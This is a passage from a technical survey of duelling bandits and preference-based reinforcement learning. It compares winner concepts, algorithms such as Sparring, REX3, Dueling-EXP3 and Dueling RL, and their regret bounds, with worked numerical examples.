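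For the linear link, Sharma and colleagues prove that this higher regret is unavoidable. They convert any duelling algorithm into one for ordinary Lipschitz bandits with numerical rewards, with twice the regret over twice as many rounds, so known lower bounds for that problem apply.

The constants are also a problem. The algorithm samples 16 log(T/δ)/r² options from each cube of side r, where δ here sets the permitted probability of failure. In ten dimensions, the first split produces 1,024 cubes of side ½. With T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, testing them all would take about 1.2 million duels, more than the whole run.

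Sharma and colleagues' main experiment uses two dimensions and 100 million duels. Over 50 runs, the reference option moved from a deliberately bad start to near the best option, and regret was well below that of a method using a uniform grid. However, the test utility subtracts weighted distances to two fixed points from 1, so it is concave and has a single peak. The experiment therefore did not test the search among several peaks that the theory allows.

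ARC-DUELLI requires the zooming dimension and an upper bound on the link's slope as inputs. Its regret bound also requires that slope to stay above a positive constant, which excludes the flat links with p > 1 that Saha and colleagues allow. Sharma and colleagues list such links as future work.

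## Duels over a finite list of options: which winner to compete with, 2014 to 2026

With a finite list of options, a learner can try every pair, so it doesn't need convexity or smoothness to guess how untested options would do. The harder problem is choosing a benchmark for regret. The usual benchmark is the Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time, but some preference tables have no such option.

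### A table without a Condorcet winner

Suppose that 40 per cent of users rank three options in the order A, B, C, another 40 per cent rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 20 per cent rank them B, C, A. If a randomly chosen user judges each duel, the row option beats the column option with these probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

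Even when every user ranks the options consistently, their combined preferences can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Real data can also lack a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other. Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot (2015), in *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits*, mention the web-search dataset MSLR30K as an example.

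The Borda winner is the option with the highest average probability of beating the others. A averages (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6, C averages 0.5 and B averages 0.4, so A is the Borda winner even though it loses to C 60 per cent of the time. Every table has at least one Borda winner, but which option wins depends on what else is on the list. Adding three exact copies of C lowers A's score to (0.8 + 4 × 0.4)/5 = 0.48 and raises B's to 0.52, while C and its copies each score 0.5. This moves B from last place to Borda winner without any change in preferences.

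Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, object to the Borda winner on these grounds, since a large set of decision rules may contain many duplicates. They propose the von Neumann winner, a probability distribution over options that wins at least half the time against every option. If the distribution puts weights a, b and c on the three options in the table, it wins at least half its duels against A when c ≥ 3b, against B when 3a ≥ c, and against C when b ≥ a. Chaining these gives

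3a ≥ c ≥ 3b ≥ 3a,

so all four quantities are equal and the weights must be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The Borda winner gets a weight of only 0.2. Any copies of C would share its 0.6 between them, and the weights on A and B would stay the same.

A von Neumann winner always exists. The proof uses a zero-sum game in which two players each choose an option. The first player's payoff is the probability that its option wins, minus one half, and the second player's payoff is the negative of that. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the most the first player can guarantee by randomizing equals the least to which the second player can hold it. The game is symmetric, so that amount must be zero, and some distribution over options therefore wins at least half the time against every option. If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner puts all its weight on that option.

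### Reducing duels to ordinary bandits

When each option has a fixed utility, the option with the highest utility is the Condorcet, Borda and von Neumann winner. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, showed that existing bandit algorithms can be used in this case to choose which options to compare. A bandit algorithm needs a numerical reward for the option it picks, so it receives 1 when that option wins the duel and 0 when it loses.

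Their proofs assume utilities between 0 and 1 and the linear link, (1 + x)/2. If the opponent comes from a fixed distribution with average utility ū, option y earns an average reward of

(1 + u(y) − ū)/2.

This is half of y's utility plus a constant shared by every option, so a bandit algorithm that does well on rewards also does well on utility. A curved link would keep the options in the same order but distort the gaps between them.

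It is difficult to keep the opponent's distribution fixed while both sides improve. The Doubler algorithm divides time into blocks, each twice as long as the last. A bandit algorithm picks the right-hand option, and the left-hand option is drawn at random from those that appeared on the right in the previous block. If the bandit algorithm is UCB, which picks the option with the highest plausible average reward, the expected regret is of order H (log T)², where H is the sum of 1/Δ over the suboptimal options and Δ is the gap in utility between an option and the best one. Doubler also works for infinite sets of options if a suitable bandit algorithm exists for them.

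MultiSBM removes one logarithm from the regret for finite lists. It runs a separate bandit algorithm for each of the K possible left-hand options, and the right-hand option of one round moves to the left in the next. The more often the best option appears on the left, the more rounds its algorithm has to learn from, and the more often that algorithm puts the best option on the right, from where it moves to the left again. This keeps the regret at order H log T for large T, rather than K times that of a single algorithm. With utilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, H is about 11.7, so over 10,000 rounds the rate is roughly 107, compared with 990 with the extra logarithm, ignoring constants. A variant in *Dueling Bandits* (2022) had about half of MultiSBM's regret in experiments.

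Sparring is a simpler method that runs two bandit algorithms against each other. One chooses the left-hand option and the other the right, and the one whose option wins gets a reward of 1 while the other gets 0. Ailon and colleagues compared Sparring with Doubler, MultiSBM and two older algorithms on six options, using fifteen combinations of utilities and link functions, plus one preference table estimated from a working search engine. Sparring had the lowest regret in all sixteen cases, averaged over 400 runs of up to 32,000 rounds.

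Ailon and colleagues could not prove a bound for Sparring with fixed utilities, because each algorithm's rewards depend on an opponent that is still learning, and the two might conceivably get stuck on poor options together. They conjectured that this adds little regret. They also stated, without including the proof, that if both algorithms can handle adversarial rewards, their regret bounds carry over to Sparring even when utilities change arbitrarily.

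### REX3

Sparring uses each duel to update one algorithm on the left-hand option and the other on the right-hand option. REX3, the exponential-weights method of Gajane and colleagues, pools this information in a single set of weights. An adversary chooses utilities xᵢ between 0 and 1 for every round in advance, and the benchmark is the single option with the highest total utility.

In each round the learner draws options a and b independently from a distribution p. With probability 1 − γ a draw follows the current weights, and with probability γ it is uniform, so every option keeps some chance of appearing. The learner then observes xₐ − x_b and updates two weights:

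new wₐ = wₐ · exp[ (γ/K)(xₐ − x_b)/(2pₐ) ],

new w_b = w_b · exp[ −(γ/K)(xₐ − x_b)/(2p_b) ].

For example, with three equally likely options and γ = 0.1, a win by the largest possible margin multiplies the winner's weight by 1.051 and the loser's by 0.951.

The learner cannot estimate xₐ itself, because a duel gives information only about differences in utility. On average, the estimate for option i equals xᵢ minus the average utility of an option drawn from p. This works just as well, because exponential weights depend only on how options compare, and subtracting the same amount from every option leaves the weights unchanged once they are rescaled to sum to one. The learner measures each option against its own strategy, so it never has to show a poor option purely for reference.

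With the best choice of γ, the expected regret is at most

2√(K ln K · [eG_max − (4 − e)G_min]),

where G_max and G_min are the total utilities of the best and worst options. This is never more than 2√(eKT ln K). The general-purpose algorithms available for this kind of feedback had guarantees of order K√T, and Gajane and colleagues give a lower bound of order √(KT), so at most a factor of √(ln K) remains.

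The theorem requires the learner to see the actual difference in utility, which amounts to a win, a loss or a tie if all utilities are 0 or 1. Under the linear link, a single win-or-loss outcome gives an unbiased estimate of this difference, because scoring a win as +1 and a loss as −1 gives a mean of xₐ − x_b. Under other links, the mean is a nonlinear function of the difference, so when utilities change between rounds, the option with the best record in duels may not have the highest total utility.

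### Why two no-regret learners reach the von Neumann winner

Without utilities, Sparring has a different justification. The two algorithms are playing the zero-sum game in which the von Neumann winner is the best strategy. Let the left learner use distributions x₁, …, x_T and the right learner y₁, …, y_T, and write q(x, y) for the probability that an option drawn from x beats one drawn from y. If each learner's regret against any fixed option is at most R, then for all options a and b,

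Σ q(a, yₜ) − Σ q(xₜ, yₜ) ≤ R,

Σ q(xₜ, yₜ) − Σ q(xₜ, b) ≤ R.

Adding these and dividing by T gives

q(a, ȳ) − q(x̄, b) ≤ 2R/T,

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the distributions over the run. The inequality holds for every a, so it also holds if a is a random draw from ȳ. But ȳ beats itself exactly half the time, and therefore

q(x̄, b) ≥ ½ − 2R/T for every option b.

If the regret R grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the left learner's average distribution approaches a von Neumann winner. For three options and 10,000 rounds, the introductory bound on regret for exponential weights with bandit feedback was 257. If both learners' regret stays within that bound, the average distribution wins at least 44.9 per cent of its duels against any option.

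Each learner faces an opponent whose behaviour keeps changing, so the algorithms must have regret bounds that hold for arbitrary rewards. UCB's guarantee is not enough because it assumes fixed reward distributions. The conclusion also applies only to the average distribution, and the distributions used in individual rounds may keep cycling. Methods that train language models towards a von Neumann winner rely on the same argument.

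### Duels with context

In web search, the best ranking depends on the query and the user. Dudík and colleagues therefore let the learner see a context before each duel and compare the learner with a set Π of policies, each of which assigns an option to every context. They treat each policy as an option in a much larger game, where the chance that one policy beats another is averaged over contexts. This game also has a von Neumann winner, which is a distribution over policies.

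Their first algorithm spars two copies of Exp4.P, a bandit algorithm that keeps a weight for each policy. Its regret is the total advantage that the best fixed policy would have had over the options shown, counting an advantage as the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. With probability at least 1 − δ, this is of order

√(KT ln(|Π|/δ)),

where |Π| is the number of policies. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the contexts and preference tables. A billion policies contribute a logarithm of only about 21, but the algorithm needs memory and time proportional to the full billion.

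Two other algorithms avoid storing the weights by calling a classification oracle, a procedure that returns the policy with the lowest total loss on a given dataset. The learner first duels random pairs. After each duel, it estimates the preference table by setting that pair's entry to K² times the outcome (+1 or −1) and every other entry to zero. This estimate is correct on average because each ordered pair is drawn with probability 1/K². The learner then computes an approximate von Neumann winner and uses it for the remaining rounds.

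Regret rises to order K^(2/3) T^(2/3) ln(|Π|/δ)^(1/3), since the exploration rounds don't use what the learner has already found. The computation is still heavy. With three options, 10,000 rounds, a billion policies and δ = 0.05, the version called SparringFPL makes about three million oracle calls, ignoring constants, and each call requires solving a separate classification problem. It remained open whether an algorithm could have both √T regret and an efficient oracle.

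### Borda regret when the tables change

Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, study arbitrary sequences of preference tables without contexts, and choose a different benchmark. Requiring a Condorcet winner would force the adversary to favour the same option in every round, which they regard as defeating the purpose of an adversarial model. They use the option i\* with the highest total Borda score. If bₜ(i) is option i's Borda score in round t, a duel between i and j costs

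bₜ(i\*) − ½[bₜ(i) + bₜ(j)].

A Borda score depends on how an option does against every other option, including ones the learner would rather not show, so one duel gives only a small part of it. Their algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, draws both options i and j independently from the same distribution p. If i, the first one drawn, wins, its estimated score is

1/(K pᵢ pⱼ),

and every other estimate is zero. If i loses, all the estimates are zero. By the same cancellation as in the ordinary bandit estimate, this averages out to i's win rate against an opponent chosen uniformly from the whole list. That list includes i itself, which shifts and rescales the Borda scores but leaves their order unchanged.

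The learner feeds the estimates into exponential weights and mixes in some uniform exploration:

pᵢ = (1 − γ) exp(η Sᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(η Sⱼ) + γ/K,

where Sᵢ is the sum of i's estimated scores so far.

In an ordinary bandit problem, pᵢ cancels out of the noise term in the regret bound. Here the opponent's probability pⱼ is in the denominator too, and nothing cancels it. If A has probability 0.98 and B and C have 0.01 each, a win for A over B gives A an estimate of 34, although no true score exceeds 1. The learner has to keep every pⱼ reasonably large, which means showing poor options more often. Since pⱼ is at least γ/K, the noise per round is at most K/γ, and the regret is at most of order

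γT + (ln K)/η + ηTK/γ.

Exploration contributes γT, and the other two terms are the usual ones for exponential weights. Choosing γ = √(ηK) and then the best η makes all three terms of order (K ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3). The theorem bounds the expected regret by 6(K ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), and a modified estimator gives a similar bound that holds with high probability.

Saha and colleagues prove a lower bound of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3) for any algorithm, so the larger exponent is unavoidable. They explain that duels with poor options may alone determine which option is the Borda winner. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, A beats C with probability 0.9 + ε, and B beats C with probability 0.9. A is the Borda winner, but duels between A and B can't show this. The learner has to duel against C, which adds regret of about 0.3 per duel, and it needs on the order of 1/ε² such duels to detect a difference of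 ε. Without them, it may use B throughout and incur regret of ε/2 per round, or εT/2 in total. The two regrets are of the same order when ε is about T^(−1/3), and both are then of order T^(2/3). This cannot happen with utilities and a linear link, because two evenly matched options have equal utility and do equally well against C.

The table in this example never changes, so the extra regret comes from the Borda benchmark rather than the adversary. The sparring algorithm of Dudík and colleagues has √T regret against arbitrary tables because its benchmark measures only how well a fixed policy would have done against the options actually shown.

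For three options and 10,000 rounds, the bounds for REX3 and Dueling-EXP3 are:

| | REX3 (regret in utility) | Dueling-EXP3 (regret in Borda score) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound rate, ignoring constants | √(KT) = 173 | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) = 669 |
| Upper bound with constants | 599 | 4,145 |

REX3 guarantees an average loss of at most 0.06 per round. The Dueling-EXP3 guarantee is 0.41, which is very weak. In the three-option table at the start of this section, Borda scores range only from 0.4 to 0.6, so no learner can lose more than 0.2 per round, and the Dueling-EXP3 bound guarantees nothing until about 89,000 rounds.

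Saha and colleagues also consider an easier case in which one option's average Borda score so far is always at least Δ above every other's. The learner duels random pairs until one option is clearly ahead, then shows only that option. The regret is of order (K/Δ²) log(KT), compared with about K/Δ for ordinary bandits, so it grows faster as the gap shrinks.

### Algorithms for both random and adversarial conditions

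A learner often cannot know whether preferences are fixed or changing. An algorithm designed for fixed preferences may fail if they change, while one designed for changing preferences explores more than necessary if they are fixed. Saha and Gaillard's *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) gives an algorithm, Versatile-DB, that works in both cases without prior knowledge of which applies. It is a form of sparring that uses the Tsallis entropy as its regularizer instead of the negative entropy that produces exponential weights.

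With this regularizer, an option's probability falls roughly with the inverse square of its excess loss rather than exponentially. If option i loses to the best option by a margin Δᵢ and the step size shrinks like 1/√t, the probability of showing i after t rounds is of order 1/(Δᵢ² t). Over T rounds, option i therefore appears about (log T)/Δᵢ² times. Each appearance adds Δᵢ to the regret, for a total of order (log T)/Δᵢ. The slower decline also maintains enough exploration to guarantee regret of order √(KT) in the adversarial setting.

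*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) states both bounds with constants. For pairwise duels with three options, the adversarial bound is about 694 over 10,000 rounds and 6,929 over a million. If preferences are fixed and both margins are 0.3, the logarithmic bound is about 1,365 over 10,000 rounds and 1,875 over a million. Both bounds hold in that case, so the logarithmic one gives the better guarantee only over the million rounds.

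These guarantees assume that the same option beats or ties every other option in every round, though the margins may change arbitrarily. The adversary is therefore much more restricted than the one in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*. The assumption also rules out the cyclic table at the start of this section.

Akash and colleagues extend the result to duels in which the learner shows m options and sees only which one won. They assume that an option's chance of winning is determined by the average of its pairwise win probabilities against the others shown. Their reduction, MetaDueling, fills all m places with copies of two options. If A beats B with probability 0.8 and the learner shows two copies of each, a copy of A wins with probability 0.7, because some of the comparisons are between identical copies. A's margin over one half shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2. The margin never shrinks by more than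 half, so the adversarial bound at most doubles, to 8√(KT) + 2, however large m is.

The reduction is neat but hard to use in practice, since a shop could hardly fill a page with ten copies of two products. It also doesn't use larger displays to learn more, although Akash and colleagues' lower bound of order √(KT) limits the possible gain in the worst case.

For Borda regret they propose a separate algorithm, SA-MiDEX. It begins by assuming that preferences are fixed and eliminates poor options, while checking whether results drift further than chance would explain. If they do, it switches permanently to an adversarial method. Its adversarial regret is of order

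K√(T log KT) + K^(1/3) T^(2/3) (log K)^(1/3),

so the T^(2/3) remains. With fixed preferences the main term is a sum of K log(KT)/Δ² over the suboptimal options, where Δ is the gap in Borda score. This is about K times their lower bound.

### Best-response regret

Dudík and colleagues compare the learner with one policy for the whole run. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, use a stricter measure, best-response regret, in which the learner faces the strongest possible opponent in each round. Let f(i, j) be the probability that i beats j minus the probability that it loses, given the current context. If the learner draws its pair (x, y) from a distribution p, the regret for that round is

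max over i of E[ ½(f(i, x) + f(i, y)) ].

The opponent i may depend on the context and on p, but not on the pair drawn from p. The learner can therefore have zero regret by drawing both options from a von Neumann winner.

Saha and Krishnamurthy point out that low regret would be impossible in general if the opponent could see the actual pair. In the cyclic table, the safest pair to show is A and C. An opponent who sees it can choose C, which has an advantage of 0.2 over A and none over itself, for an average of 0.1. Every other pair gives the opponent a larger average advantage, so the regret would be at least 1,000 over 10,000 rounds whatever the learner did. Under the regret defined above, always showing A adds 0.2 per round, while drawing both options with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 adds none.

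Saha and Krishnamurthy assume that the true preference function belongs to a known class (realizability). Their algorithm achieves the optimal regret rate in polynomial time, which settles the question Dudík and colleagues left open. But it requires an online regression oracle, a procedure that predicts each duel's outcome in turn and stays accurate even if an adversary chooses the data. Such oracles are often impractical for complicated function classes.

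Saha and Schapire (2025), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, replace this with an offline oracle, which only has to fit a function to data already collected, as ordinary model training does. For K options, they obtain best-response regret of order K√T, up to logarithms. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, this is 300 for three options, but for 100 options it equals the number of rounds. They also extend the method to continuous sets of options, with regret of order √(dT) for dimension d.

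Saha and Schapire present RLHF as a main application. Only the continuous version could help there, because it avoids counting the possible responses. To use it, a developer would have to represent responses as points in a space of moderate dimension and find a function class that contains the annotators' true preferences.

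## Comparing whole trajectories: regret in sequential decisions, 2020 to 2026

In the duels so far, the learner's choice has no effect on what it faces next. Preference-based reinforcement learning covers cases where it does, such as a robot that has just dropped a cup or a chatbot that annoyed its user with its first reply. A judge compares two complete attempts at a task, and the learner has to work out which of its many decisions made the difference. Regret of order √T is still possible, but the algorithm with the clearest proof is too slow for all but small problems. Mirror descent gives more practical updates, but its guarantees need either feedback at every step or a judge who looks only at how an attempt ended.

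### Episodes, policies and credit

An episodic Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions and a fixed number of steps, H. At each step the learner sees the state s, takes an action a and moves to a random next state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on s and a, and are called the dynamics. A policy gives a probability for each action in each state, and in a history-dependent policy these probabilities can also depend on everything that happened earlier in the episode. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H). The same policy can produce different trajectories, because both the policy and the dynamics can be random.

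In a utility model, each trajectory has a return r(τ), often the sum of the rewards for each state and action in the trajectory. The judge sees one trajectory from each of two policies and prefers the first with probability σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)).

A duel between two 50-step episodes gives the learner one bit of feedback about 100 actions. If a robot drops a cup at step 30 and loses the duel, that bit does not distinguish the drop from the 49 harmless actions in the same episode. The learner can solve this credit-assignment problem only statistically, from many duels, because harmless actions also appear in episodes that win. When returns are sums of rewards, each duel is a noisy measurement of one combination of those rewards, and the learner fits the rewards to many such measurements, much as in a regression.

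Some rewards stay unknown however many duels take place. Adding 1 to every reward at the first step and subtracting 1 from every reward at the second changes no return, so no duel can detect it. Fortunately it changes no policy's value either. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) makes use of this for learning from recorded duels. The proof bounds the error in comparing a new policy with the one that collected the data by

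√(H · C · V),

where V is the variance of the error in the estimated returns, and C measures how well the data cover the states and actions that the new policy visits. An error that shifts all returns equally has no variance and does no harm. The data need to cover individual state–action pairs, not whole trajectories, which is a far lighter demand. With 50 states and five actions there are 250 pairs, but about 10²⁴ sequences of ten pairs.

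*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early method with a regret analysis. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible dynamics and utilities. For each duel, it draws two samples from this distribution, runs the best policy for each, and updates the distribution with the result. The samples differ a lot at first and become more similar as evidence builds up. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't bound the regret after a particular number of episodes.

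### A judge compares samples, not averages

Suppose that policy A returns 0 with probability 0.6 and 6 with probability 0.4, while policy B always returns 2. A has the higher mean, 2.4. Under the logistic link, A wins 11.9 per cent of duels when it returns 0 and 98.2 per cent when it returns 6. Its overall chance of winning is

0.6 × 0.119 + 0.4 × 0.982 = 0.464,

so the policy with the higher expected return loses most of its duels.

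This happens because the judge sees one sample from each policy, so the link acts on each difference before averaging. The link flattens out for large differences, so a huge win counts for hardly more than a comfortable one. If A's better outcome were 60 instead of 6, its mean would rise to 24 but its win rate only to 47.2 per cent. Putting the two original means into the link gives σ(0.4) = 0.599, which wrongly predicts that A wins more than half the time.

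With a linear link, the order of the two steps makes no difference. It makes little difference when returns differ only slightly, because every smooth link is nearly linear over a short range. If all the returns in the example are divided by ten, A wins 51.0 per cent of its duels.

Policy A maximizes expected return, but B is the Condorcet winner and therefore the von Neumann winner, so either could be called best. A learner that only counts wins for each policy will choose B. To find A, the learner has to record which trajectory it showed in each duel and apply the inverse link function to each trajectory's win rate before averaging. The win rates of 11.9 and 98.2 per cent correspond to differences in return of −2 and 4. Their weighted average is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 4 = 0.4, which is A's true advantage in expected return.

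### Dueling RL

In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) proved explicit √T regret bounds for trajectory duels. They describe each trajectory τ by a vector of d known features, φ(τ), and assume that its score is ⟨φ(τ), w⟩ for some unknown weight vector w. A logistic link turns differences in score into win probabilities, which makes this a generalized linear model. The features can describe a whole episode, such as whether a robot ever dropped anything, so the score need not split into a reward for each step, and the best action may depend on the history.

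Let φ(π) be the average features of policy π. After each duel the learner refits w by maximum likelihood, using the trajectories that the judge actually compared. It then discards any policy that some other policy beats by more than the remaining uncertainty could explain. From the surviving set Πₜ it picks the two policies that maximize

‖φ(π¹) − φ(π²)‖, with ‖x‖ = √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

The matrix V adds up the feature differences from past duels, so a direction the learner has often tested is measured as short. The learner therefore chooses the most informative duel between policies that might still be the best.

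This rule is optimistic because it keeps a policy as a candidate until the data rule it out, and it limits regret. If π¹ is in Πₜ, its estimated shortfall against the best policy π\* is at most γ‖φ(π\*) − φ(π¹)‖, where γ sets the width of the confidence region. The error in that estimate adds at most the same amount. With high probability π\* is also in Πₜ, so this distance cannot exceed the distance between the two policies the learner chose. Each chosen policy's shortfall is then at most 2γ times the uncertainty the duel will reduce. Because there are only d directions to learn, the uncertainties over T duels sum to order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors.

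In every round, the learner refits the model and searches the whole set of policies again. It takes no gradient step and incurs no penalty for moving away from its last policy, so none of this is mirror descent.

If the learner knows the dynamics and scores are bounded, the regret is of order κd√T, up to logarithmic factors. Regret here is the average shortfall in expected score of the two policies being compared. κ is the reciprocal of the link function's smallest slope, so a wide range of scores inflates the bound, as it does for Kumagai's algorithm. The dependence on d and T is nearly the best possible, because linear bandits already have a lower bound of order d√T. But the constants are so large that, with ten features, scores between −1 and 1, and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about 100 million duels.

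If the learner must also estimate the dynamics for S states and A actions, the theorem's rate is

κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2) S√(AdT).

The abstract gives a smaller rate than the theorem, (√d + H² + S)√(dT) + √(SATH), and the conference version of *Dueling RL* (Saha, Pacchiano and Lee, 2023) repeats it. For ten features, ten steps, 50 states, five actions and a million duels, the theorem's rate comes to about 16 million and the abstract's to about 530,000. The theorem's rate is safer to rely on.

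A more serious objection is that the learner has to search over history-dependent policies, because the best policy may depend on history. A problem with ten states, two actions and five steps has about 1.7 million possible histories. A deterministic policy picks one of two actions for each history, so there are about 2 to the power of 1.7 million such policies. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) calls the algorithm "computationally infeasible" for this kind of reason. The regret bound shows how well a learner with unlimited computing power could learn from the duels.

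Pacchiano and colleagues also define the probability that one policy beats another by applying the link function to the difference in their mean scores. For policies A and B, this formula gives A a 59.9 per cent chance of winning, but A actually wins 46.4 per cent of the time. The theorem on scores still holds because the learner fits w to individual trajectories, but it does not bound how often the learner's policies would lose to a rival.

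### Turning preferences back into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, convert duels into approximate rewards for an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their interface stores one reference trajectory τ₀, produced by a random policy, and the set of reward functions that fit the duels so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory τ, the interface checks whether the functions in the set give roughly the same difference in return between τ and τ₀. If they do, it returns that value without consulting the judge. Otherwise, the judge compares τ with τ₀ many times, and the interface applies the inverse link function to τ's share of wins to get the difference in return.

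The interface averages duels between the same two trajectories, so it recovers returns correctly and avoids the trouble with policies A and B. But the judge's mistakes have to be independent across repetitions. One person who answers the same question a hundred times will probably give the same answer each time, so in practice the method would need many people who share the same utilities.

The theorem guarantees that the learner needs no more episodes than the underlying algorithm would need with real rewards, provided that algorithm tolerates small errors in them. The number of questions for the human judge can be much larger. With 50 states, five actions, ten steps, a judge who compares single state–action pairs, and a target expected return within 1 of the best, the rates are 250,000 episodes and about 160 million questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of questions also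 grows with the inverse square of the link function's smallest slope. For whole trajectories, that slope can shrink exponentially with the number of steps, H, and at 20 steps the inverse square is about 2 × 10¹⁷. Wang and colleagues conjecture that some local measure of the slope could replace the smallest one.

They reduce the number of preference queries by building preferences directly into an optimistic algorithm, and they bound the total shortfall at order √T in many standard problems. However, every duel compares the learner's new trajectory with the same arbitrary reference, and the bound counts only the new policy's shortfall. Duelling regret counts both options, so it would grow linearly in T if the reference is poor. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but it's bad for users of a live service, who would keep being shown the poor reference.

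Two impossibility results show why the link matters so much. In the first, the learner doesn't know the link. Three final states have these win rates: s₁ beats s₂ 70 per cent of the time, s₂ beats s₃ 80 per cent, and s₁ beats s₃ 90.3 per cent. A logistic link explains them with utilities 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A link made of straight pieces explains them equally well with utilities 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now suppose one action leads to s₁ with probability 0.61 and to s₃ otherwise, while another always leads to s₂. The gamble has an average utility of −0.024 under the logistic link and 0.005 under the other. Whether to gamble depends on the link, and no number of duels between these states can settle which one is right. (The printed proof has the probabilities 0.61 and 0.39 the wrong way round, which would make the safe action best in both cases. Swapping them restores the result.)

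In the second, the judge never makes a mistake, so the win rates are all 100 per cent. They fit utilities of 0.5, 0 and −1 as well as 1, 0 and −0.5, but an even gamble between s₁ and s₃ is worse than s₂ under the first set of utilities and better under the second. When the learner was looking for the minimum of a fixed function, a perfectly reliable judge was the easiest kind, because the learner only had to rank points. With random outcomes, the learner must also estimate how far apart their utilities are, which it does from how often the judge errs.

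For preferences without an underlying utility, Wang and colleagues look for the von Neumann winner among policies. It coincides with the policy of highest return when a utility model holds and the dynamics are deterministic. If the judge compares only final states, such as how clean a robot leaves the kitchen, two learning algorithms can play against each other, each in its own copy of the environment. The algorithm whose final state wins gets a reward of 1 at the last step. This is Sparring with policies in place of options, so both algorithms again need guarantees that hold when rewards change arbitrarily.

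A suitable algorithm needs on the order of S²AH³/ε² duels to reach a duality gap of ε (the total that the two players could still gain by deviating). For S = 50 states, A = 5 actions, H = 10 steps and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.25 billion duels, ignoring constants and logarithms. The approach doesn't extend directly to judges who consider the whole trajectory, because their verdict isn't equivalent to a reward for each state and action. For such judges, Wang and colleagues use an optimistic method instead.

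### Occupancy measures

Many algorithms for arbitrarily changing rewards use mirror descent or something close to it. Expected return is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities, which are the obvious variables to update, so the tangent inequality behind the mirror-descent bound does not hold for it. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the only reward is 1, earned by going left to state x and then taking action a. One policy always goes left and then takes a, so its return is 1. Another always goes right and would take b at x, so its return is 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that goes left half the time and takes a half the time at x. Its return is ¼, but concavity would require at least ½.

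The occupancy measure q(s, a) of a policy is the probability that an episode visits state s and takes action a there. The expected return is the sum of q(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in q. The possible occupancy measures form a convex set, because the only constraints are linear equations requiring the probability of arriving in a state to equal the probability of acting in it. Averaging the two policies' occupancy measures gives q(x) = ½ and q(x, a) = ½. The corresponding policy goes left half the time and always takes a at x, since q(x, a)/q(x) = 1. Its return is ½, the average of the two policies' returns.

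With linear losses on a convex set, mirror descent works as it does for probability distributions, and negative entropy is again a natural regularizer. But the equations that link one state to the next rule out a simple closed-form update, so in every episode the learner has to solve a convex optimization problem over all the states.

A cheaper method runs exponential weights separately in each state. It rests on the performance-difference lemma, which says that the regret equals

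Σₛ q\*(s) Σₜ ⟨πₜ(·|s) − π\*(·|s), Qₜ(s, ·)⟩.

Here Qₜ(s, a) is the expected loss over the rest of the episode if the learner takes a in s and then follows its current policy πₜ, and q\*(s) is the best policy's probability of visiting s. Because q\*(s) is the same in every episode, the whole policy has small regret if the weights in each state have small regret with Qₜ as their loss. This holds even though the overall objective isn't convex in the action probabilities. The hard part is then estimating Qₜ, particularly in states that the best policy visits often but the learner rarely visits.

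### Borda regret in every state

Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, apply both methods to preferences that an adversary may change between episodes. Their judge compares options within each state rather than whole trajectories. In every state it visits, the learner shows the judge two of K options, observes which one wins, and moves to a next state that may depend on the pair. On a shopping site, for example, the two products shown may affect what the customer looks for next. The learner gets H bits of feedback per episode and knows which state each bit concerns, so most of the credit-assignment problem disappears. Tsuchiya and colleagues leave adversarial comparisons of trajectories to future work.

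Each pair's loss is 1 minus the average Borda score of its two options in that state. The regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed policy. For simple duels, worst-case regret against the Borda benchmark must already be at least of order T^(2/3), because duels with poor options may be the only ones that reveal the winner. Here such duels can also lead to bad states.

The lower bound uses an example in which every informative duel sends the learner to states with high losses for the rest of the episode. Finding an option with an advantage of ε takes on the order of K/ε² informative duels, which now add about H each to the regret instead of a constant. Without them, the learner loses about ε on each visit. Balancing the two and adding up over the states gives

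(H³SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

for T episodes, once T is at least SK. If the pair on show had no effect on the next state, the rate would be smaller by a factor of H^(1/3).

The first algorithm matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor when the learner knows the dynamics. It runs follow-the-regularized-leader, a close relative of mirror descent, over occupancy measures. The learner minimizes the sum of all past loss estimates plus the regularizer, whereas mirror descent steps from its last point. The two methods coincide when the regularizer is negative entropy, the step size is constant, and the learner is choosing a plain probability distribution.

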